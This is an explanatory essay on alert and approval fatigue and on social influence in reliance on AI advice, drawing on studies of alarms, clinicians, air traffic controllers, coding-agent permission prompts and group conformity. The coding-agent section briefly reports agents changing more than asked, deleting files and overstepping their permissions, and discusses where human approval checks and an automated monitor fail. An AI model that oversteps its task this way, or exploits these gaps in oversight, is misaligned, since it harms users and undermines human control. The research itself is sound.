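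Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings as they become frequent, repetitive or often false. Approval fatigue is declining scrutiny of requests for permission as they pile up. The same loss of attention therefore leads people to rely too little on warnings and too much on the requests they approve. Both terms describe behaviour, and "fatigue" may be the wrong word for its cause. A clerk who stops reading these messages might be worn out, but she might also have formed a habit or worked out that they seldom matter.

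### When the alarm is silent

A warning system's silence is also an output, because it means that the system has found nothing wrong. Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), used "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for relaxing when it is silent. "Reliance" usually has a broader meaning, so "reliance on silence" is clearer here.

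Compliance should depend on what share of alarms are true, and reliance on silence should depend on what share of unflagged cases are safe. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent and the software flags 100 invoices, including 9 of the 10. Only 9% of the flagged invoices are fraudulent, but 99.9% of the unflagged ones are safe. Suppose also that a phone call costs $10 and catches 60% of frauds, and that each bad payment loses $1,000. Before the cost of the call, phoning about a flagged invoice saves $54 on average, and phoning about an unflagged one saves 67 cents. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost, the clerk should phone about every flagged invoice, even though 91 of the 100 are legitimate, and about none of the others.

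In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) tested whether false alarms and missed problems affect separate responses. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials, and the student had to press a key when it did.

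One group had no help, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond when a true alarm sounded | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
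| Telling failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Share of the alarm's mistakes that students went along with | – | – | 35% | 5% |

(The first figure for the group without an alarm comes from the same trials.)

Students whose alarm missed some problems but was never false rightly responded at once when it sounded. Students whose alarm was often false took more than four times as long, longer even than students with no alarm. They eventually went along with 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring them, but they apparently checked the gauge first.

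They also steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm while their own alarm was silent, even though its silence guaranteed that nothing was wrong. False alarms therefore weakened both compliance with the alarm and reliance on its silence, while misses weakened only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people find a false alarm more noticeable and more annoying than a miss, so they stop trusting the whole system. Other experiments have found that misses also lower compliance a little.

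The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and its alarms were wrong 40% of the time, so the sizes of these effects won't transfer to a hospital. It is also less about repetition than it seems. The students knew about the false alarms before the first trial, so they may have been slow from the start out of sensible caution, rather than because repeated alarms had worn them down.

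### A million reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined whether clinicians become less responsive to alerts and, if so, why. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as one that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

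One possible explanation is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort into useful and useless. Another is desensitization, in which an alert works well at first but gradually loses its effect on people who keep seeing it.

The records fit overload better than desensitization. Acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept about 10% with two more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference. Six new reminders ran long enough to test desensitization. Only the flu vaccine reminder lost its effect after an early peak, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been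 vaccinated elsewhere.

Low acceptance may cause repeated reminders as well as result from them, because a clinician who dismisses a reminder to order a test will probably see it again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload, though Ancker and colleagues suspect that something unmeasured about the clinicians' patients accounts for it. They also cite evidence of desensitization from a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

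A low acceptance rate may also reflect bad timing. The clinics' reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing such alerts because they had opened the record for another reason. One participant felt no fatigue, since the alerts were too poor for anyone to rely on.

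Ancker and colleagues measured how readily clinicians accepted alerts, but they did not review whether the dismissed alerts deserved to be dismissed. Their study therefore does not show whether clinicians were dismissing the wrong ones.

Evidence from air traffic control better shows whether people can tell true alarms from false ones. A system warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, with the rate ranging from 28% to 58%. The researchers expected a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers who heard more false alerts would ignore true ones or respond to them late.

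Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by the same group, examined a nearly identical set of alerts from five facilities and concluded that "Cry-wolf appeared to be absent". Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. But a study that counted only how often controllers responded would have reported alert fatigue, even though the controllers were ignoring the right alerts.

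Hospital wards look worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on monitoring patients, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting and positive ones in 14. Some staff ignored alarms that might have meant a patient was deteriorating, and some switched alarms off. (A tally of studies does not show how large the effects were.)

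The difference may be due to how much effort it takes to check an alarm. A controller is already watching both aircraft and can judge an alert at a glance. A nurse who hears a monitor from the corridor has to walk to the bed, and Dixon's students had to interrupt their steering to do sums. This explanation fits all three cases, but it is a guess from comparing very different jobs.

People who can't easily check alarms may respond to them about as often as alarms turn out to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Ancker and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation for low response rates. It would work poorly for the clerk, who would call to check roughly 9 of her 100 flagged invoices. Unless she could tell the frauds from the false alarms, she would catch, on average, fewer than one of the nine frauds.

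### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

People clicked through permission requests long before AI agents made them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 in which people habitually accepted consent boxes that resembled familiar ones, and research from 2012 in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. It also cites a 2013 study in which the effect of warnings depended strongly on their design, so the habit is not inevitable.

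AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, have made approval requests far more frequent because many of them ask before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

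An approval rate of 97% is very weak evidence of how carefully users reviewed the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who objects only to harm will approve 99.9% of them, which is more than these users did. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that agents were making better requests. Anthropic does not explain how it counted either figure. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same users are willing to say no. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change.

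Measuring how carefully people check approval requests requires planting one that they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with its agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

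Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

This is the largest experiment on approval fatigue so far, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what fatigue would produce. But each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the prompt's position at random. Someone who clicks quickly gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them. If the planted prompt appeared after a set amount of time, the late group would contain more fast clickers and would catch fewer commands even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group.

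About 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it, before a long run of prompts could have tired them. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work. They may also have cared less than usual because they were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that an automated check, a second AI system that reviews each action, would replace most permission prompts by default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier article, the company was more modest about the check, which had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped. It called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The typical user seems much easier to outperform. In *Auto mode is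 now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked for independent confirmation of other claims in the announcement but accepted this one, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real".

The experiment needs to be repeated by researchers with no commercial interest in the result, on projects that the participants care about. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

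Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a careful review of the finished code can miss actions the agent took while writing it, such as deleting a file.

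Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. People who pay attention to risk may be more likely to notice and admit their own shortcuts, which in a survey would look the same as taking more shortcuts.

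### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds. A developer then has to read for about 2.8 hours, on average, to catch one harmful request. At $60 an hour, each catch costs about $167. Reading every prompt is worth it if the average harmful action would do more damage than that, as losing a customer database certainly would but losing a temporary file would not.

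But this assumes that 10 seconds of reading always reveals the harm. If it does so 17% of the time, as for the testers early in a session, one catch takes about 16 hours and costs $980. At 5%, it takes 56 hours and costs $3,300. (Testers who clicked without reading presumably spent much less than 10 seconds, so these figures describe someone who makes the effort and does no better.)

Reading an approval prompt may reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents going wrong, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge it. Prompts typically show the command the agent wants to run but not its effect on the user's files, which even an experienced developer may be unable to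 work out from one line. A rested, attentive person would approve such a request too.

The rate of rare harm is also difficult to learn from experience. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a developer has a 37% chance of seeing none in her first 1,000. At 100 prompts a day, she would spend ten working days reading them without any apparent benefit. She can't tell from this experience whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, though her decision about whether to read the prompts should depend on it.

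Clicking "approve" without reading the prompt may reflect fatigue or good sense. A sensible person will stop reading if a harmful action would do little damage, or if the prompt doesn't show enough for anyone to judge it. This may describe Anthropic's testers, since nothing they approved could hurt them. The decline over a session could also be reasonable, because 50 harmless prompts in a row are some evidence that the next will be harmless.

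The evidence is mixed on whether people save their attention for the prompts that matter. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the share of developers who often skipped close review was lowest when an agent asked to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest when it asked to use the internet or outside tools (36%). That ordering is sensible, but low risk does not explain why developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

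In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, participants described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval might therefore come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, even if the person has not come to trust the agent. In one group of the biography experiment, over-reliance also grew across short sessions with rests between them, which hints at habit.

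An experiment could separate these explanations by paying some testers for every harmful prompt they caught. If the paid testers still caught most of them after 50 prompts, the unpaid testers were probably making a reasonable choice to save effort. If the paid testers started well but got worse despite the pay, fatigue or habit would be the better explanation. If they failed from the beginning, the problem would be the prompts themselves.

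### Fewer, larger decisions

All of these explanations are reasons to ask people less often and tell them more each time. One way to ask less is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can act freely because it can't damage anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that approving sandboxed actions automatically reduced prompts by 84%. If all the prompts that disappeared were harmless, the developer's 1,000 prompts become 160, one of which is harmful, and she can catch it with 27 minutes of reading instead of 2.8 hours. But if the sandbox is set up incorrectly and has a gap, a harmful action can go through without anyone seeing a prompt.

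People can also approve a plan for the whole task instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain" and lists plan review among the alternatives. A developer who replaces 50 ten-second prompts with one plan can spend eight minutes reviewing it without taking longer overall. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad ones users approved.

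A plan also can't list everything the agent will later do. About half of the developers in Wu's survey had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked it to. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise saw agents go beyond the task while staying within their permissions. Plan approval can catch a misguided approach, but it will probably miss a single destructive command halfway through a sensible plan. To catch such a command, the agent still needs to stop at particular points. 65% of the developers surveyed wanted it to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

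Software could learn from a person's past approvals which prompts to stop showing. But if the person approved them out of habit or hurry, the software would learn to skip the checks they had been neglecting.

Ancker and colleagues recommend showing clinicians fewer repeats of the same reminder for the same patient. They cite a hospital whose pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before it retired irrelevant drug alerts and 86% afterward. That is a small improvement, and it shows that people still considered most of the remaining alerts useless.

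Agent designers will face the same difficulty when they choose which actions should make an agent stop. A narrow rule will miss some harmful actions, but a broad one will interrupt the developer all day over harmless changes. She will then treat the special prompt much as the New York doctors treated their drug warnings.

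## Colleagues, groups and the wish to fit in

When one person has stopped reading approval requests carefully, a manager might add a second reader. Suppose the accounts clerk's company makes a colleague countersign every large payment. The colleague might catch a fraud that the clerk missed, or he might sign because she already has and the invoice software recommended paying. She might also check less because she knows he will look. And if everyone else in the office accepts the software's recommendations, she may keep her doubts to herself.

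### Two reasons to agree

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. Asch then put each participant in a room with his accomplices, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the wrong answer 37% of the time on average, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once.

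Informational influence means following others because you treat their view as evidence, as when someone thinks "they can't all be wrong, so I must be seeing it badly". Normative influence means following others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. A participant who saw the lines perfectly well but went along with the group to avoid looking foolish was under normative influence.

Letting people answer in private is one way to separate normative from informational influence, because only normative influence should then fade. When Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tried this in 1955, people conformed less often but still conformed sometimes, which suggests that both influences contributed.

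Either influence could lead the clerk to accept more AI outputs or fewer, depending on what her colleagues think of the software. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they haven't judged for themselves. If five colleagues all copy the software's recommendation, their agreement gives her no more evidence than the recommendation alone.

### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 2000. The experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on four simulated flights. The students had to use a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, and press a button when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could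 be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen but had a stack of multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

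If one person misses about 31% of the six unannounced events, or 1.9 of them, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though a rough calculation suggests it might not have detected one smaller than about 0.7 of an error. The pairs were evidently not watching independently.

One reason could be social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people tried to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The multiplication problems could be another reason, since people tend to pay less attention to an automated system when they have other tasks to do. Skitka's experiment can't separate these explanations because every co-pilot had problems to solve. Having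 a busy co-pilot is realistic, but a colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more.

Excessive trust in the aid seems a less likely reason. In a companion experiment in which everyone worked alone, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid relied on it too much even though they underestimated it, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%.

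Skitka and her colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions did not clearly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Crews who learned about the two kinds of automation error, and how people come to make them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after standard training. Nothing they tried reduced the number of missed events.

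### Who wins when two people disagree

Skitka's co-pilots could stay silent, but *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) required group members to talk to each other. The 326 participants, recruited online, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They were shown the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial system that several American states have used. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until their group agreed.

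Groups followed the AI more often than individuals, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more accurate and understood the system no better. But when they overturned one of its wrong predictions, they were more confident in their decision. This might help at work, where a clerk will find it easier to tell her manager that the software is wrong if a colleague agrees with her.

In the chat logs, members often started from the AI's prediction and sometimes used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups relied on the AI more.

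Breaking ties this way can greatly increase reliance on the system even if nobody trusts it more. Suppose two clerks independently judge the same hundred invoices as before, with 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and each clerk accepts 75% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. The table compares two rules for settling their disagreements, with a bad payment again costing $1,000 and a needless hold $50.

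| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Good decisions | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 60 | 10 | 70 | $11,000 |
| Two clerks, software breaks ties | 75 | 15 | 80 | $15,250 |
| Two clerks, either can hold a payment | 45 | 5 | 60 | $6,750 |

The pair makes more good decisions, but also more of the expensive mistakes, when the software breaks ties than when either clerk can hold a payment. Countersigning lets either clerk hold a payment, so it should reduce over-reliance, provided the colleague actually checks the invoice himself.

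Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members had different styles of thinking relied on the AI less than groups of similar people, but were no more accurate. Their differences of opinion seem to have made them less willing to accept the AI's predictions without making them better at spotting the wrong ones.

### A second opinion

A colleague can influence a decision just by giving an opinion, without sharing responsibility for the outcome. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on this, with 428, 516 and 336 participants. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's verdict on the screen. In the first experiment, some also saw another online worker's verdict.

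People who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Both changes were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. People took longer to decide and felt surer of their correct decisions, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

When an AI is usually right, a colleague's disagreement with it is less informative than it seems. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a colleague is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases with two possible answers, they will disagree on 38, and the AI will be right on 24 of those. Someone who drops the AI's answer whenever the colleague disagrees will be wrong more than six times in ten. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' data, second opinions often contradicted the AI on reviews it had judged correctly, which seems to have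 cancelled out much of the benefit of getting a second opinion.

In the second experiment, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI instead of a person. The results were much the same. If people had wanted to fit in with the other worker, a human's view should have moved them more than a machine's, so the influence was probably informational. But the other worker was a stranger who would never learn what the participants decided, so normative influence had little chance to appear.

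In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once over-relied on the AI less than comparable people who never saw a second opinion, without clearly under-relying on it more. This held only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may also differ from those who don't, and when Lu and colleagues counted everyone who had the option, the trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance returned. Asking only when in doubt is still a promising idea, but it works only to the extent that people doubt the AI's wrong answers.

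Colleagues who talk can explain their reasons, which might influence people more than a bare verdict would. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, Alsobay (2024) let some people talk to each other directly and showed others a summary of their peers' decisions. Neither changed trust in the algorithm on average. Both changed how much explanations and performance feedback affected trust, but Alsobay detected no effect on how well people used the algorithm's advice.

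The peers in the online experiments were also strangers, whereas the clerk will see her colleagues again, and one of them may have chosen the software. We can probably learn more from experiments like these about how people use each other's opinions as evidence than about how they behave when disagreement could end a friendship.

### Giving way to a machine

Liel and Zalmanson (2025) argue in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* that people go along with AI for some of the same reasons that Asch's participants went along with a group. In four studies, 1,445 online workers did a simple image-sorting task with AI recommendations. They could do it perfectly without help, yet substantial percentages of them followed plainly wrong recommendations. In an earlier version of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), which covered three studies and 1,085 workers, Liel and Zalmanson reported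 that workers did this in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks.

The two familiar explanations for such behaviour are that people believe the AI knows better and that they want to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson propose a third, normative pressure. In their account, an algorithm has some standing because an employer or society has adopted it, so workers may feel uncomfortable contradicting it even when they can see that it is wrong.

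Liel and Zalmanson argue that honest belief in the AI doesn't explain the over-reliance, mainly because the task was so simple. People who can sort the images perfectly don't need the AI's knowledge. The simplicity also makes saving effort a somewhat less likely explanation, because ignoring an image saves little when one glance is enough to sort it. As direct evidence of pressure, Liel and Zalmanson measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the over-reliance. Workers also conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large impact on real life.

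This is a reasonable argument against the simplest version of honest belief, but a person who can do a task perfectly can still doubt herself on a particular image. A worker who sees a cat and reads "dog" may wonder whether she missed a dog in the corner or misunderstood the instructions. In either case, she treats the AI's answer as evidence.

The argument against saving effort as an explanation is weaker. Online workers often do large numbers of small tasks for little money, so even a glance slows them down. A worker who clicks "accept" without looking at the image will follow wrong recommendations that she would have recognized at once. The result on real-life impact doesn't help to rule this out, because we would expect people to look harder when they think the work matters, just as we would expect them to put up with more discomfort to get it right. That result does count further against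 honest belief, since someone who really thought the AI knew better would have no reason to abandon it when the stakes rose.

A worker who thinks the AI is probably right will feel uneasy about contradicting it, so some of the discomfort could result from informational influence. Liel and Zalmanson claim only that discomfort explains part of the effect. Their design shows that people follow AI advice they are able to reject, and it makes normative pressure a plausible cause but doesn't isolate it.

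A clean test would keep the AI's accuracy the same and change only its standing. Zhong's doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (2024), comes close. Zhong varied how much formal authority human and AI advisers appeared to have, and found that this alone made no significant difference to people's decisions. In another experiment, an adviser could decide whether participants would be punished. That power changed participants' decisions, often for the worse, and the effect was about the same for human and AI advisers.

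So standing alone did little, while the power to punish did a lot. That is awkward for Liel and Zalmanson if an algorithm's legitimacy is supposed to be enough. But their workers may have been thinking of someone who could punish them. Employers on crowd-work platforms can usually refuse to pay for work they consider wrong, and a worker might guess that hers will mark her answers against the AI's. She would then label the cat a dog in order to be paid. This is normative influence of a kind, but the employer exerts it and the AI only indicates what the employer seems to want. (Pressure from a superior who can assign blame raises further questions of its own.)

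Zhong also found that human and AI teammates had a comparable informational influence on people, but that normative influence was stronger in human teams. Liel and Zalmanson's 2023 studies seem to conflict with this, because workers followed recommendations from an algorithm more than identical ones from humans. The findings are compatible if the workers thought the algorithm was more competent, or closer to the employer, than an unseen person. Neither explanation would mean that people care more about a machine's approval than a colleague's.

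### Three against one

People can now put the same question to several AI systems, so researchers can recreate Asch's unanimous group with machines. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants made 50 predictions about either a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They first answered without advice and were right about 64% of the time. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, but not always the same ones.

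Three AIs helped people more than one did on the income and dating tasks. On income, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs brought no further improvement. Adding advisers did not consistently make people more willing to follow the majority either, but agreement among the advisers did. With a panel of three, people who had started out disagreeing with the majority switched to its answer at these rates:

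| Task | All three AIs agreed, and were right | All three agreed, and were wrong | Two against one, majority right | Two against one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the published rates at which people kept their own right answers.)

People were much more willing to switch their answers when the panel was unanimous, but there is little sign that unanimity helped them tell right advice from wrong. On two of the three tasks, they followed a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

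That doesn't make it foolish to follow a unanimous panel. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the probability that they are right when they all agree is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

When three AIs split two against one, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The AIs in this experiment were trained on the same data, so their errors overlapped and their agreement was weaker evidence than the formula suggests. But people still had good reason to give more weight to a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba also did not control when the AIs agreed. The AIs probably agreed more often on easier cases, so the comparison mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of how easy the case was.

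In some of Asch's experiments, most people resisted the majority when they had a single ally. One dissenting AI in a panel of five had a similar but milder effect. It cut the rate at which people switched to the majority from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, though the drop on the income task was not significant.

This independence was not always useful. On the reoffending task, when people initially disagreed with the panel, their final answers were right 67% of the time if all five AIs agreed but only 37% of the time if one dissented. By the formula above, four independent AIs against one are as likely to be right as three against none. A designer who adds a dissenting AI to protect people from a wrong majority will also lead some of them to reject a majority that is right.

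Participants did not seem to feel much social pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average rating of how pressed or pushed they felt never exceeded 1.6 in any of the nine combinations of task and panel size. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine, and nine tests have a better than one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. A few people said they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others said they had treated it as a vote.

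Tsuchiya and Baba then gave the AIs names, face photographs and a conversational tone for another 88 people. If a wish for approval were driving the results, the human-like panel should have swayed people more. But on the income task, participants switched 63% of the time with the human-like panel and 64% with the ordinary one, and the differences on the other tasks were not significant either. This fits Zhong's finding that AI influences people mainly as a source of information.

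### Being seen to take advice

The social influences described so far have mostly been opinions about the case, from people or machines. Colleagues' opinions about a person who uses AI can also make her use it less.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to label 50 blurred images each. For each image, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", then saw an AI system's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could switch. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

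An HR specialist would score every worker afterwards, and 30% of the workers would get an offer of more work at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was to judge only who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

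| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers took less of the AI's advice when the specialist could see them taking it, and they made a little over one extra mistake per 50 images. This drop is small, but the workers were competing on accuracy. The AI was more accurate than any of them working alone, so most of the advice they turned down would have helped them.

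Almog found no sign that the workers whose switching was visible were turning down mainly the bad advice. He randomly reversed 14% of the switches made by the workers whose switching was hidden, which brought their reliance down to the level of the visible group. Their gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3. The visible group's extra refusals did no more good than random ones would have, so being watched made these workers less ready to accept advice but no better at judging it.

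Almog explains the trade-off with a simple model. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in her own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is less than *κ*. If the evaluator also marks her down for relying on the AI, she should switch only when

$$p < \kappa - \lambda$$

where *λ* is the penalty for each unit of reliance, measured in units of accuracy.

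A later part of the experiment suggests how large *λ* might be. Workers who returned for the second job scored the profiles of other workers, and could earn more if the people they rated highly did well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. A worker who expected that penalty would switch to advice that was right 85% of the time only if she was less than 49% sure of her own answer (0.85 − 0.36), so she would keep even a coin-flip guess.

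The evaluators knew that the second job came with the same AI. Their judgment would have made more sense for a job without AI, because when two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more right by herself.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a sentence for their public feedback. Among workers told that the feedback would also reveal whether they used the AI more than average, 25.8% wanted the sentence to mention confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of those whose switching had been hidden. Almog concludes that people worry that heavy reliance on AI looks like a lack of confidence. But the instructions may have encouraged this worry, because they reminded the workers whose AI use would be revealed that heavy reliance might concern future employers. Praise for hard work was still the most popular choice in both groups.

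A similar objection applies to the main result but does little to reduce its relevance to work. Telling workers that an evaluator will see how often they switched suggests that the number of switches matters, whatever they are told about accuracy. An office dashboard that counts accepted recommendations gives workers the same impression.

The concern persisted even when Almog told some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. Workers often said that this had only raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. In an online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people ignored AI advice and did worse because of how they might look to others, even when others' opinions could not affect their pay.

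In four experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), the same researchers' summary of three of the studies, describes a hiring task with real incentives in which people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did. Jessica Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that she became interested in the subject after employees said they hesitated to use AI because of its social effects, not because its output was poor.

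Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. The engineers rated its author 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI seemed less trustworthy.

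These studies measure a penalty for using AI at all, which can have different results from a penalty for accepting too many of its outputs. Almog's workers could not hide their switching, so they did less of it. Someone who writes reports with a chatbot can hide it, and *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, warns that the penalty can lead employees to do so. They then rely on AI as much as before, but their colleagues don't know which parts of a report need checking. A survey of such an office would underestimate how much people use AI.

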